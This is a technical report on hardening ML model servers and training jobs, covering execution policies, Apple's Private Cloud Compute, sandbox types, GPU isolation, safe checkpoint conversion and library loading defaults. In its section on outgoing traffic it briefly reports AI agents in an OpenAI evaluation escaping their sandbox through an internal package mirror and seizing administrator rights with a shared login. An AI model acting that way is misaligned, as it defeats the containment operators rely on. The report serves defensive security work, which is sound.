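A strict IPE policy blocks all of this CPU code. It blocks the compiled library because the file is outside the signed image, and the oneDNN routines because they are not backed by a file. The policy cannot make an exception for a trusted compiler, since IPE has no property that describes code in memory. GPU instructions are unaffected, so a server that does all its heavy computation on GPUs may lose less than one that runs models on CPUs. It still cannot use any supporting CPU code that its tools generate while working.

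One solution is to compile the model ahead of time, which PyTorch can do by exporting it and compiling it into a package with its own shared library. If the build system does this and puts the package on the signed image, the kernel accepts the library like any other. The operator has to choose the model, the range of input sizes and the type of processor beforehand, and changing any of them requires a new image. This suits a service that runs one model for months, but not a researcher who edits the model several times an hour.

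Saved compile caches, which vLLM loads unchecked, can also go on the image. On a dm-verity volume, the kernel verifies every block it reads, whether code or data, so nobody can alter the cache unnoticed. But if the cache lacks a routine the server needs, the server has to compile it or run more slowly without it.

The other solution is to compile in a separate process. A worker with permission to create new code produces libraries, and the server, which lacks that permission, only loads them. IPE cannot apply different rules to the two processes, because its properties describe files and only one policy is active at a time. The worker therefore needs its own machine or virtual machine, or the operator needs a control that works per process. SELinux, the access-control system in many Linux distributions, can allow one type of process to execute newly written memory while forbidding another.

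The server's kernel also needs a way to verify the worker's output. fs-verity makes a finished library permanently read-only and gives it a hash that a signing service can sign. But if the service signs whatever the worker sends, an attacker who takes over the worker can run code in the server.

### How far Linux deployments have got

The kernel documentation recommends IPE for fixed-function devices, such as network firewalls, whose owner installs all the software and does not expect it to change. It describes using IPE on general-purpose computers as a long way off, partly because distributions sign most packages but not the individual files inside them, so installing packages in the usual way leaves many unsigned programs on the machine. A server that only ever runs one model is similar to a fixed-function device, unlike a research cluster where people install packages daily.

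Microsoft has tried to bring IPE to machines that run customers' containers. Its Azure Linux with OS Guard, a preview product for Azure's Kubernetes service, keeps system files on a dm-verity volume and verifies the layers of container images. During the preview, IPE runs only in audit mode, which logs violations without blocking them. Microsoft has since replaced the product with Azure Container Linux, which is generally available and supports NVIDIA GPUs. The replacement keeps the verified system volume but does not currently support IPE. On GPU servers, it therefore protects the system's own files from changes but has no rule against executing a new file stored elsewhere.

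### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple went much further with Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which answers requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to handle itself. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* described the design in 2024, when PCC ran only on servers with Apple chips and a reduced version of Apple's operating systems.

Such a server can run only code that appears in a list Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads the list, and nobody can change it while the machine runs. The system also rejects requests to create memory for just-in-time code. Model files have the same kind of integrity protection as the code. The servers have no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging, so even Apple's administrators cannot load extra software to investigate a fault.

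Apple also lets outsiders check part of this. It publishes a hash of all the code in each release in a transparency log, a public record from which it cannot remove entries undetected. Each server produces an attestation, a hardware-signed statement identifying the software it is running. A user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attestation matches an entry in the log. Researchers can download the software images, run them in a virtual environment on a Mac, and read the source code of some security-critical parts. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists a reward of up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code.

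This makes it hard for Apple to run secret software, but it does not prove that the published software does what Apple promises. Apple may publish an image up to 90 days after its entry in the log, so devices can trust a release before outsiders can examine it. Apple also doesn't provide reproducible builds, which would let others compile the source code and confirm that it produces the published program. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, had to reverse-engineer the software on users' devices. They found that the servers accepted login tokens with invalid signatures, although Apple's published source code contains a signature check. The attackers they considered would still need a second, valid token, so the flaw did not let them in, but it shows that reading the source code is not enough to establish which checks are active.

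A flaw that Apple fixed in 2026 shows a limit of rules that check only code. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that the first program to run on a PCC server unpacked software archives without properly checking the file names inside them, so a crafted archive could write files to the server's data volume. A researcher used this to write a settings file for Apple's own logging service, which then sent records about requests to an outside address, including the length of prompts and the app that sent them.

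The attack needed only approved code, because the logging service was on Apple's list. The attestation did not cover settings on the data volume, so a tampered server would have looked the same as a clean one. Apple paid $150,000 for the report, although the researcher tested the attack only in the virtual environment and Apple's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) limits it to attackers with a privileged position on the network.

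*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) argues that even with reproducible builds, an outside reviewer would also have to study the weights, the settings, the tools that the model can call and the routes by which data can leave. Any operator who locks down execution on a model server faces the same problem, because the publisher still supplies the configuration and the chat template. According to the contents list recorded by ConductAtlas, Apple's security guide includes a chapter on properties and downloadable assets that can change while a PCC server runs.

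Under these restrictions, Apple gives up much of the flexibility that other operators expect. It wrote a new machine-learning system in its Swift language, and its engineers have to diagnose faults from a fixed set of metrics. They can add new routines only in a signed and logged release. According to Dittmar and colleagues, outside developers have no general interface to the service, so PCC does not have to support models or code from strangers. Few organisations control as much of their hardware and software, and most depend on PyTorch and NVIDIA's tools.

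In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's devices still trust only software that Apple has approved, and Apple has promised to publish that software too. Apple kept its five general requirements, including the ban on privileged access, but the announcement does not mention the ban on just-in-time code. If that ban also holds on the new machines, they would be evidence that a large service can run on NVIDIA GPUs without compiling CPU code at run time.

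## Sandboxes around the loading process

Execution rules like Apple's determine which code may run on a machine, while a sandbox limits what that code can reach. Operators need sandboxes even when every loading control works, because approved software has flaws, and an attacker who exploits one can do whatever the process can.

### A memory flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server

llama.cpp includes an optional RPC (remote procedure call) server, which lets one machine use the GPUs of others to run a model that is too large for it. On 26 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck disclosed a flaw in this server, CVE-2026-137567. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains the cause. Before copying data into a tensor, the server normally checks that the destination lies inside the memory reserved for it. It skipped this check if the destination tensor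 had no elements, so the copy could overwrite other parts of the server's memory. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), which reproduces the US government's description, says an attacker could crash the server or run code. The server has no authentication, so the attacker only needs to reach its network port.

No loading control would have refused this server, because the operator installed it on purpose and it could have come from a locked package or a signed disk image. The attack needs no malicious model, Python file or library. A strict IPE policy would stop an attacker from adding new machine code, but an attacker who can rewrite a program's memory can sometimes misuse the code already in it.

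The fix, build b12658, came out two days before the disclosure, and Faisal knew of no attacks as of 27 November. The same server had earlier flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes one in which the server skipped its memory checks if a different field was zero. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) describes another, in which the server kept using memory it had already released. The developers fixed these in builds b8492 and b8585. The November flaw first appeared nearly 3,000 builds later, in b11450, so operators who kept their software up to date received the flaw in an update.

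An update is not always available. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) reports ten other flaws in llama.cpp, five of which had no patch as of 1 June 2026.

llama.cpp's *README.md* calls its RPC server "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network or in a sensitive environment. *Root Cause*, a researcher's review of the server, found the message-handling code mostly sound and considered the lack of authentication and sandboxing the greater problem. By default the server accepts connections only from its own machine, but its intended use requires opening it to at least one other. A firewall can restrict the port to that machine, but if an attacker takes over that machine, only a sandbox around the RPC server limits what they gain next.

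### Four kinds of boundary

| Sandbox | Where the boundary runs | What an attacker inside still reaches |
|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | Between the process and part of the kernel | The kernel code behind each permitted call, and any files and connections the filter leaves open |
| Container | Around the process's view of files, other processes and the network | The host's kernel, through most of its system calls |
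| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | Between the program and a substitute kernel | The substitute kernel and, if that fails, a short list of host system calls |
| Small virtual machine, such as Kata Containers | Between a complete guest system and the software that runs it | The guest's own kernel, then the virtual machine software and its simulated devices |

With all four, the attacker also gets the process's own memory and any credentials, weights or user data the operator has put inside.

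Linux's system-call filter, seccomp, lets a process install a list of rules, and the kernel refuses any call that breaks them. llamafile, which packs a language model and the software to run it into one file, installs such a filter by default when it runs as a server. According to llamafile's *Security* guide, the server can then answer connections but cannot open new ones, write files or start programs. The ban on new connections stops an intruder from using the server to attack other machines. The guide describes this ban as the most valuable restriction because it keeps an intruder from sending data out, which is slightly too optimistic, since someone who breaks in by sending a malicious request already has a connection on which the server can reply.

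llamafile's filter lets the server read any file that its user could read, since a server may learn a file's location only when a request arrives. An operator can narrow this to the folders that hold the program and the weights, but everything else in those folders stays readable. llamafile also applies the sandbox to itself, so it offers no protection from a malicious llamafile, whose author could have removed it.

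Containers make it easy to give a process only the files it needs, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel. TechRadar's *Linux users beware* calls 2026 a big year for serious kernel flaws that let an ordinary user gain higher privileges, citing Copy Fail and Dirty Frag as examples. A process in a container may be able to use such a flaw to take over the host, unless a filter happens to block the system calls the exploit needs.

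gVisor, which Google developed, puts a substitute kernel called the Sentry between the program and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary process that implements Linux's system calls in the Go language. When the program makes a call, the Sentry does the work and, if necessary, makes its own calls to the host, which a seccomp filter restricts. To reach the host, an attacker generally needs a flaw in the Sentry and then another in one of the permitted host calls. gVisor's *GPU Support* cites CVE-2022-0185, a Linux kernel flaw that an attacker reaches through the calls for creating container-like environments. Under gVisor those calls go to the Sentry's own implementation, and the filter would block them even if the attacker had taken over the Sentry.

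Kata Containers runs each container in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates its isolation as stronger than gVisor's because the host still handles some of gVisor's calls. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) reports that Kata uses more resources than Docker and takes longer to start, while gVisor cannot run programs that need system calls it lacks.

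Virtual machines also have flaws. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD*, a Czech report from late 2026, describes one in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. On hosts with AMD processors, a user with few rights inside a virtual machine could read and change the host's memory, including memory used by other virtual machines. The flaw was in the code for running one virtual machine inside another. Until fixed kernels were available, administrators could protect a host by turning that feature off, which doesn't affect a model server that never uses it.

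### Why a GPU weakens the boundary

A program that uses an NVIDIA GPU must communicate with NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the host's kernel and therefore has full control of the machine. Most sandboxes keep a program away from the kernel, so they must make an exception to allow GPU access. llamafile installs no sandbox when it uses a GPU, because none of its rule sets covers what the drivers need. Its guide describes this as the common case in production.

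Once a sandbox allows GPU access, that access is hard to narrow. Programs control the GPU mainly through a single system call, `ioctl`, which passes the driver a command number and a block of parameters. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design document for its GPU support, explains that one of these commands covers a further set of commands, selected by a value in the parameters. A seccomp filter can check the command number but cannot read parameters stored in memory, so it has to allow or block the whole set.

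The driver also needs frequent repairs. In 2023, gVisor's developers observed that NVIDIA published driver flaws in moderately large batches every three to four months. Edera, which sells stronger container isolation, complains in *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* that NVIDIA's GPU software for Kubernetes puts four kernel modules on every machine in a cluster, even those that never run GPU work. Its claim that the whole stack is closed-source goes too far, since gVisor's GPU support relies on NVIDIA's published driver source. But publishing the source does not reduce the amount of code a hostile program can reach. The software that sets up the container adds to the risk, as the `LD_PRELOAD` flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit showed.

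### GPU access in gVisor and virtual machines

gVisor gives the program a stand-in for the driver. When the program issues a GPU command, the Sentry copies the parameters into its own memory, sends the command to the real driver on the host, and copies the results back. This amounts to an allowlist, because the Sentry has to know the layout of a command's parameters before it can copy them. The developers compiled the list by running many GPU programs and recording what they used. Graphics and video functions stay off unless the operator asks for them.

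A flaw in a command on the list still affects the host, because the real driver runs that command. gVisor also adds no separation between programs on the same GPU beyond what the driver and the hardware provide. Its documentation therefore tells operators to install driver updates promptly. But NVIDIA may change the driver's interface in any release, and gVisor accepts only specific driver versions. An operator may have to wait for gVisor to support a new version before installing a security fix from NVIDIA.

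Cloud providers usually give a virtual machine a whole physical GPU, an arrangement called passthrough. The guest runs the GPU driver in its own kernel, so an attacker who exploits a driver flaw takes over that kernel but still has to escape the virtual machine. The attacker can also try to attack the GPU itself, which they control directly. Passthrough prevents the provider from sharing the GPU among customers.

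Some newer data-centre cards can appear as several smaller devices, each assigned to a different virtual machine. Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines* describes how to set this up on cards such as the L40S. Sharing a card this way requires NVIDIA's management software on the host, so guests can again attack some of the vendor's host code.

### What isolation costs on a GPU

gVisor's documentation describes the cost for GPU work as negligible but gives no figure. The claim is plausible for the calculations themselves, because the program exchanges data with the GPU through shared memory and the Sentry handles only the control commands. gVisor's *Performance Guide* likewise reports no extra cost for ordinary memory access once the memory is set up. A program that makes many system calls, for instance to read thousands of small training files, would pay more.

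Bitchebe and Balmau (2025), in *MaLV-OS*, measured the slowdown from passthrough by training three models, for image segmentation, object detection and speech recognition, on a physical server and in a virtual machine with the same number of processors and amount of memory. Training took 13% longer in the virtual machine on average, across one to eight GPUs. The worst case was image segmentation on eight GPUs, which took 37% longer. That model needs a lot of data preparation on the CPU, which virtualisation slows down, and adding GPUs shortens only the rest of the job. The tests used V100s, which are several generations old, and the researchers expect a larger gap on newer cards because a faster GPU spends more of its time waiting for the CPU. A language-model server prepares much less data, so its slowdown is probably smaller.

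Dividing one GPU among containers in software also adds overhead, which *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) measured at 10–20% of throughput. The software enforced each container's compute limit with only 85–93% accuracy. The paper recommends MIG, NVIDIA's method of dividing a GPU in hardware, for operators who need strict isolation.

Cloud providers also offer confidential virtual machines, which encrypt a guest's memory so that the provider cannot read it. They protect the guest from the host, but not from a malicious checkpoint inside the guest. The slowdown depends on how often data moves to the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured less than 10% overhead for a 7-billion-parameter model running on an H100 GPU with vLLM, and the overhead shrank as batches and inputs grew. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped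 models in and out of an H100. Throughput was 45–70% higher in ordinary mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31–41%, mostly because the models had to be encrypted and decrypted as they loaded.

### Converting a checkpoint in a disposable sandbox

A production server needs only the numbers from a pickle checkpoint, but somebody has to run the pickle program to get them out. An operator can do this once per checkpoint, in a sandbox with nothing worth stealing. Conversion doesn't need a GPU, so the sandbox can have a strong boundary without a driver inside it:

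1. A separate process downloads the checkpoint from a pinned commit.
2. The operator starts a new small virtual machine with no network, no credentials and no GPU. It contains the conversion software, a read-only copy of the checkpoint and an empty output folder, and has limits on memory, disk space and running time.
3. Inside, a script loads the checkpoint, with `weights_only` on if the file allows it, and writes the tensors to a safetensors file.
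4. The operator copies out that one file and destroys the virtual machine.
5. Another process, which has never opened the original, checks the new file.
6. If the file passes, the operator records its hash. Production servers load only files whose hashes are on record.

The checker in step 5 has to treat the new file as hostile, because any malicious code in the checkpoint ran in step 3 and could have written anything to the output folder, including a malformed file meant to exploit the next program that reads it. The checker should accept only a valid safetensors file with the tensor names, shapes and number types that the architecture requires.

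The checker should also recalculate each tensor's size. A tensor with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of two-byte numbers takes up 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes. The checker should reject the file if it lists a different length for that tensor, or a position from which the tensor would run past the end of the file.

The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in Ollama versions before 0.17.1, which lacked this check. Cyera's estimate of 300,000 exposed servers refers to this flaw. An attacker could upload a GGUF file that declared a tensor far larger than the data in the file, and ask the server to make a new model from it. While converting the weights to a more compact number format, Ollama read past the end of the data and copied whatever lay next in its memory into the new model. The attacker could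 then tell the server to upload that model to a registry the attacker controlled. The leaked memory could contain API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations.

The attack worked because Ollama converted an untrusted file inside the serving process, which held secrets in memory. It needed no pickle file and ran no code on the server. In the disposable virtual machine, the same error would have copied fragments of the conversion program's own memory, and the machine would have had no network to send them over.

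The hash in step 6 closes the check-to-use gap, provided the server hashes the same copy that it reads. Similarly, llama.cpp's security policy, as revised in *security : add note about RPC and server functionality* (Gerganov, 2025), tells users to compare downloaded weights with a known-good hash. A publisher's hash only proves that the download is intact, whereas the hash from step 6 also means that the operator has checked the file.

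Conversion stops malicious pickle code from running in production, however well disguised it is. It also removes everything in the checkpoint that isn't a tensor, such as leftover training objects. Using a new virtual machine for each checkpoint prevents one publisher's code from tampering with another publisher's weights.

Several dangers remain:

- A learned backdoor survives, because conversion preserves the weights. Malicious code could also write different weights in step 3, but the publisher could have put those in the original.
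- The configuration, the chat template and any remote code reach the server by other routes, so the operator has to review them separately.
- The malicious code might escape from the virtual machine through a flaw like the one in KVM. The host that runs conversions should therefore hold no production secrets either.

### Training jobs are harder to confine

A model server on one machine can give up most of its permissions after it starts. It needs network access to download its model, and a token if the model is private, but afterwards it usually needs only read access to the weights and a port for incoming requests. llamafile, for example, downloads the model before installing its sandbox. A training job, which may run for weeks, needs to write checkpoints until it finishes and often reads new data throughout, so its credentials must last for the whole run or be renewed.

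Workers in a training job also share storage, so an attacker who takes over one can usually change the checkpoints from which the whole job will resume. If those checkpoints are pickle files, every other worker may run the attacker's code at the next restart. Saving the weights as safetensors and the rest of the run's state as plain values prevents this, though the attacker can still corrupt the saved values.

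The storage server is also a target. TechRadar reports a flaw called NFS2ROOT in the Linux kernel's server for NFS, a common way of sharing files over a network. The flaw, which was 12 years old when it came to light, gives root access to anyone who can connect to the server's port. Exploit code is public, although there were no reports of attacks. A sandbox around a training worker does not prevent this attack if the worker needs access to that port, because the attack takes place in another machine's kernel.

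The machines in a job are also exposed to one another. PyTorch's distributed features run whatever work they receive, so an attacker who compromises one worker can compromise the rest. Large models spread over several servers have the same problem. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports that the security company Oligo found that vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and other projects read pickled messages from unauthenticated network connections. The pattern went back to Meta's Llama software, and in at least a few cases developers had copied the code from one project to another. These messages never pass through the checkpoint loader, so checkpoint controls don't affect them.

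A sandbox for this kind of job should therefore surround the whole group of machines, and each job should have its own storage folder and a network that no other job can reach. An attacker who breaks into one worker may then gain access to the entire job, but not to other jobs or the organisation's other models.

### Outgoing traffic and credentials

Most of the malware and several of the attacks in earlier sections needed the process to contact an outside address, either to fetch more code or to send out stolen data. The most useful network rule is to refuse outgoing connections by default and permit a few named destinations. A single-machine server with its model already on disk may not need any. The rule has to be enforced outside the process, in a firewall or the container platform, so that code inside the process cannot change it. It should also cover the cloud metadata service. This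 rule would have blocked the last step of the Ollama attack, when the server uploaded the stolen memory contents to an attacker's registry.

Any network destination a sandbox is allowed to reach is a possible way out of it. OpenAI reports that the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion reached the internet from their own sandbox by exploiting flaws in an internal package mirror. In an earlier evaluation run, in June, agents had used a login shared by many sandboxes to gain administrator rights over the company's mirror. The operator should treat any mirror or proxy that a sandbox can reach as part of the boundary, patch it as urgently as a kernel, and give each sandbox its own read-only login.

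The credentials inside the process determine how far an intruder can go next. A separate process can fetch the model, so that the server never holds the download token. If a process does need a credential, the operator can limit it to one task, such as reading one model's folder or writing to one training run's folder, and have it expire within hours. For a long training job, a small service outside the sandbox can issue replacements. An attacker who controls a worker can still request them, but the operator can cut that worker off at once, without finding every copy of a permanent key. These measures don't protect data that the server has to hold, such as users' conversations.

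An application that uses outside AI companies' models can leave the API keys in a gateway such as LiteLLM, which adds them to each request. The gateway then holds every key, so it needs its own limits. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* describes a flaw in LiteLLM before version 1.83.9 that let a user send requests to any server with the AI company's key attached. A firewall rule that let the gateway connect only to the AI companies' addresses would have kept the keys from reaching an attacker's server.

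## What restriction costs and how projects choose defaults

Sandboxes take time to set up, and many people who load a model from the internet never use one. Their main protection is the library's default behaviour. A permissive default loads whatever the user asks for, including code from strangers, while a restrictive one refuses anything that could run such code until the user consents.

### The argument for permissive loading

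The case for loading freely has three premises:

1. New architectures need new code, which the library does not yet have.
2. Reviewing that code before anyone can run it delays the use of new models.
3. Users can identify publishers and decide whom to trust.

New architectures need new code, but most uploaded models use existing ones. On the three largest hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied, between 1.7% and 4.7% of repositories contained custom code. Many of these were probably adapted copies of a few well-known models, since the researchers note that one major release often leads to thousands of derivatives. If so, one implementation in the library could replace the code in many repositories.

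The number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. The researchers attribute the peak to Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, but Qwen 3 came out on 29 April, so it can explain little of that month's total. By August 2025, the monthly number had fallen to 1,258.

Restricting remote code can cause delays. Siddiq and colleagues analysed 612 developer discussions about the settings that permit it. Some developers could not deploy models with custom code on managed services that restrict it, such as Amazon's SageMaker. Others could not enter such models in public leaderboards that forbid custom code. But a user who wants a new model on its release day can already allow its code with one setting. Avoiding delay is therefore a reason to offer that setting, but not to enable it by default.

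Users can often identify a model's publisher, but that does not make the files safe. Hugging Face's verified badge confirms an organisation's identity but involves no audit of its code. Attackers can also take over a genuine publisher's account or build system, as happened in the LiteLLM theft. Well-known publishers still use formats, such as pickle, that would let such an attacker run code. Kellas and colleagues counted more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel that existed only as pickle files.

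Insiders are also a risk. *BC-Breaking Change*, the notice that announced PyTorch's stricter default, cites an attack by an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, who disrupted training on a large cluster, partly by inserting code into model checkpoints. An employer can easily identify an intern, but usually only after the damage is done.

### The argument for refusing by default

The opposite case also has three premises:

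1. Most loads need no code from the publisher, so refusing it costs most users nothing.
2. Users cannot judge a file while they are loading it, so the safe outcome should be the one they get by doing nothing.
3. Users who need an exception can make one deliberately.

Restricted loading causes little disruption on average, but a lot for a few groups of users. PyTorch's restricted loader would reject files in only 15.4% of popular pickle-only repositories, yet it rejected every flair model that Kellas and colleagues tried.

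A safe default can also make users careless. In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, Keras's "safe mode" made practitioners much more comfortable, yet Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat the mode as a security boundary and conceded that the name might be poor. The survey did not measure behaviour, so it does not show that people loaded riskier files as a result. The finding supports modest names more than it supports permissive defaults. PyTorch's `weights_only`, for example, is named for what it loads, and the documentation lists its remaining dangers.

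The most practical objection is that users who hit errors switch the protection off. Someone with a deadline will probably try whatever makes the error disappear, and may leave that change in the program for every later file. PyTorch's error message lists `weights_only=False` first, before the narrower option of permitting a single callable. Siddiq and colleagues also found developers who copied repositories, edited model files by hand or patched a library's internals to avoid enabling remote code. Some of these workarounds may be safer than enabling it, but each leaves the developer with a private copy to maintain.

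Many exceptions are also less deliberate than the argument assumes. In the same discussions, some developers thought `trust_remote_code` only allowed loading metadata. Others confused it with pinning a revision, or assumed it worked the same way in every framework. The discussions cannot show how common these mistakes are, because for the largest sources the researchers kept only posts with the setting's name in the title, which favours people who were having trouble with it.

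A user who disables the protection is no worse off, for that file, than under a permissive default. Under a permissive default, a dangerous call also looks like any other, but under a restrictive one somebody has to write `weights_only=False`, which a reviewer can search for.

### PyTorch 2.6 and the libraries that depend on it

PyTorch warned users from version 2.4 that `weights_only` would become the default. It made the change in test builds before releasing it in version 2.6 on 29 January 2025. In the release announcement, PyTorch (2025) called the change an important security improvement and acknowledged that it broke backward compatibility.

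The notice by mikaylagawarecki set out which files would be affected:

| Contents of the file | Under the new default | Advice to users |
|---|---|---|
| Tables of ordinary tensors | Loads as before | None needed |
| A whole saved model object | Fails | Set `weights_only=False` for that load |
| Custom tensor types, NumPy arrays and other objects | Needs the user's approval | Add the necessary classes and functions to the allowlist |

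The failure on whole model objects came partly from the old habit of saving the entire model. PyTorch had long recommended saving only the table of weights, and people who followed that advice had little to change.

Developers could also use TorchFix, a code-checking tool, to find calls that did not specify a loading mode. For programs whose code the user cannot edit, PyTorch provides an environment variable, `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, that restores the old behaviour for such calls. It is convenient, but it removes the protection from all of them throughout the process, and nothing in the source code indicates that the protection is off.

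Libraries responded differently. ONNX Runtime adopted the restriction. *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* (onnxruntime) changed two tools to prefer it, and in May 2026 *Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls* (adrianlizarraga, 2026) extended it to the others. Stating the setting explicitly is useful even after PyTorch 2.6, because the same tools may run on an older version.

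A Vanderbilt University laboratory's copy of Coqui TTS, a speech-synthesis library, contains both responses. coqui-ai's *Fix*, a commit in that copy, turned the restriction off "for PyTorch 2.6+ compatibility" in a general loading function that can open files from remote storage as well as the local disk. The commit also hard-coded the setting, so a caller who passes `weights_only=True` gets a Python error about a duplicate argument. Elsewhere in the copy, coqui-ai turned the restriction on for files that hold voice data and audio statistics. A developer had evidently found that some files worked with it.

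Flair's maintainers turned the restriction off entirely, which Kellas and colleagues attribute to convenience and pressure from users. The maintainers could instead have kept the restriction and allowed Flair's own classes only while loading Flair's own models, but they would then have had to vouch that each class was safe to load even when an attacker controls its contents.

HiddenLayer's *Flair Vulnerability Report* (2026) treats the choice as a security flaw, CVE-2026-3071, with a severity of 8.4 out of 10. The flaw is in the function that loads flair's language models, and it affects every version from 0.4.1 to the newest at the time. The danger therefore predates PyTorch's restricted loader, and the opt-out preserved it. HiddenLayer emailed the project in December 2025 and again in February 2026, and published the report on 26 February after receiving no reply.

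The people most affected by the opt-out did not choose it. The published function has no parameter for turning the restriction back on, and users see no error that would prompt them to make a choice. An operator can force restricted loading with PyTorch's other environment variable, but flair's models will then probably fail to load until the operator permits their classes.

That variable does not affect all of flair's loaders either. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-76843 Detail*, the official packages for versions 0.15.0 and 0.15.1 still contain a clustering module that reads model files with Python's ordinary pickle. An earlier vulnerability record listed 0.15.0 as fixed because the maintainers had dropped clustering from the documented features.

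Flair and Coqui support the objection that people switch protection off, though in both cases library developers did it for their users. vLLM's hard-coded consent to remote code had the same effect. But the new default in PyTorch 2.6 also protected people whose libraries did not restrict loading. For example, the flaw in the Transformers training class affected only installations with older versions of PyTorch, because the new default applied the restriction that the developers had left out.

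These few projects cannot show how often developers opted out, but they do show what happens when a developer forgets about security. A permissive default then exposes every user, while a restrictive one usually produces an error that somebody reports.

### What five hubs enforce

A library's defaults apply on the user's machine, while a hub decides what to accept and what to tell people before they download it. Siddiq and colleagues compared five hubs as they stood in October 2025.

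| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Checks on uploads | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 of 2,107,935 (1.74%) | Automatic scans for malware, dangerous pickle files and leaked secrets | Warnings on the site, and a scan result for each file |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 of 192,556 (3.20%) | No malware scan documented | Community guidelines only |
| ModelScope | 3,193 of 68,736 (4.65%) | No automatic scan documented | A warning about remote code after the download |
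| OpenMMLab | 16 of 16 | Maintainers review every contribution | None |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 of 26 | No automatic scan documented | Documentation, and an optional prompt |

The researchers identified custom code by a repository's tag or file names, so the counts may include some models that also load without it. The counts also measure repositories, not downloads, and a few of the models that need custom code are very popular.

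OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision projects that had 16 repositories, is the only one of the five where somebody reviews all code before publication. If each review took one hour, checking the 4,898 custom-code repositories that appeared on Hugging Face in April 2025 would have required about 30 full-time reviewers that month. A hub could reduce the work by recognising identical copies, but it would still have to check every altered copy.

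Automatic scans take far less effort and find less. Digregorio and colleagues showed that an attacker could distribute files exploiting the Keras and Skops flaws through Hugging Face without its scanners detecting them. Scans also flag many harmless files. Siddiq and colleagues ran a tool that searches for known malware patterns, and it flagged 6.98% of the custom-code repositories on Hugging Face. More than four-fifths of the matches were for a signature that identifies a 3D graphics format. Bandit flagged 7.70% of the repositories, and 78% of its findings there were ordinary `assert` statements, which programmers use to check assumptions.

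Siddiq and colleagues recommend that hubs sandbox custom code by default. None of the five hubs did so when a model loaded. A hub can sandbox only code that runs on its own machines, so when a user downloads a model, the user's library has to sandbox the code or ask for consent to run it.

PyTorch Hub, which fetches models from GitHub repositories and runs their Python code, has since adopted a stricter default. It used to print a warning and continue. According to the PyTorch 2.11 release notes, it now asks the user to confirm before running code from a repository that is not on the trusted list. This stops code from running unnoticed, but the user still has to judge the repository and may agree without checking.

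### Four middle courses

Maintainers and operators have options besides allowing or blocking everything. These differ mainly in who does the work and whom the user has to trust.

| Course | Main cost | Whom the user trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the architecture to the library | Maintainers' time, and a wait for users | The library's maintainers |
| Approving one repository at a fixed revision | A review of each new version | The publisher's code as the reviewer read it |
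| Generating a policy for each library | Analysis of the library, and some rejected models | The library's source code and the analysis tool |
| Running an internal mirror | Storage and staff | The organisation's own staff and servers |

Adding an architecture to the library removes the need for consent, and one review then serves everyone who uses the model or its derivatives. Developers in the discussions often asked for this. But maintainers must support the code for years, so they are unlikely to accept every experimental architecture. Users also remain exposed to mistakes in the library, such as vLLM's hard-coded consent.

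Approving a model's code at a fixed revision suits models that the library does not support yet. For each version, a reviewer must read a few Python files, including those in any second repository that the first one uses, and can still miss hostile code. PyTorch Hub's confirmation is weaker because it applies to a whole repository, so the user's approval can carry over to versions later than the one they had in mind.

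Policies generated per library, as in PickleBall, cover only pickle files, not Python code in the repository. Flair users would gain the most, because no user would have to review a model's callables. But PickleBall rejected about a fifth of the harmless models in its test.

An internal mirror can enforce the other three decisions in one place if staff choose what enters it. Copying everything automatically undermines them. In August 2024, OpenCSG gained 3,863 repositories with custom code, which Siddiq and colleagues attribute to a new feature for copying from other sites in bulk. If a hub copies files without the original site's scan results, its users lose those warnings. Siddiq and colleagues also describe an attack in which someone alters the files on a mirror or in a local cache while the original stays clean. Checking files against hashes recorded at approval would reveal the change.

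### Choosing for a cluster, a service and a hub

People on a research cluster try new architectures constantly, so a ban on remote code would mostly lead them to evade it. It works better to approve individual repositories at fixed revisions and keep the approved copies on an internal mirror. Researchers who cannot wait for a review can run the code in a sandbox without shared credentials or write access to other people's checkpoints. The ByteDance case is a reason to restrict checkpoints from colleagues as well as from strangers. Requiring `weights_only` for all shared checkpoints causes little disruption if teams save plain tensors, and teams with custom objects can permit their own classes.

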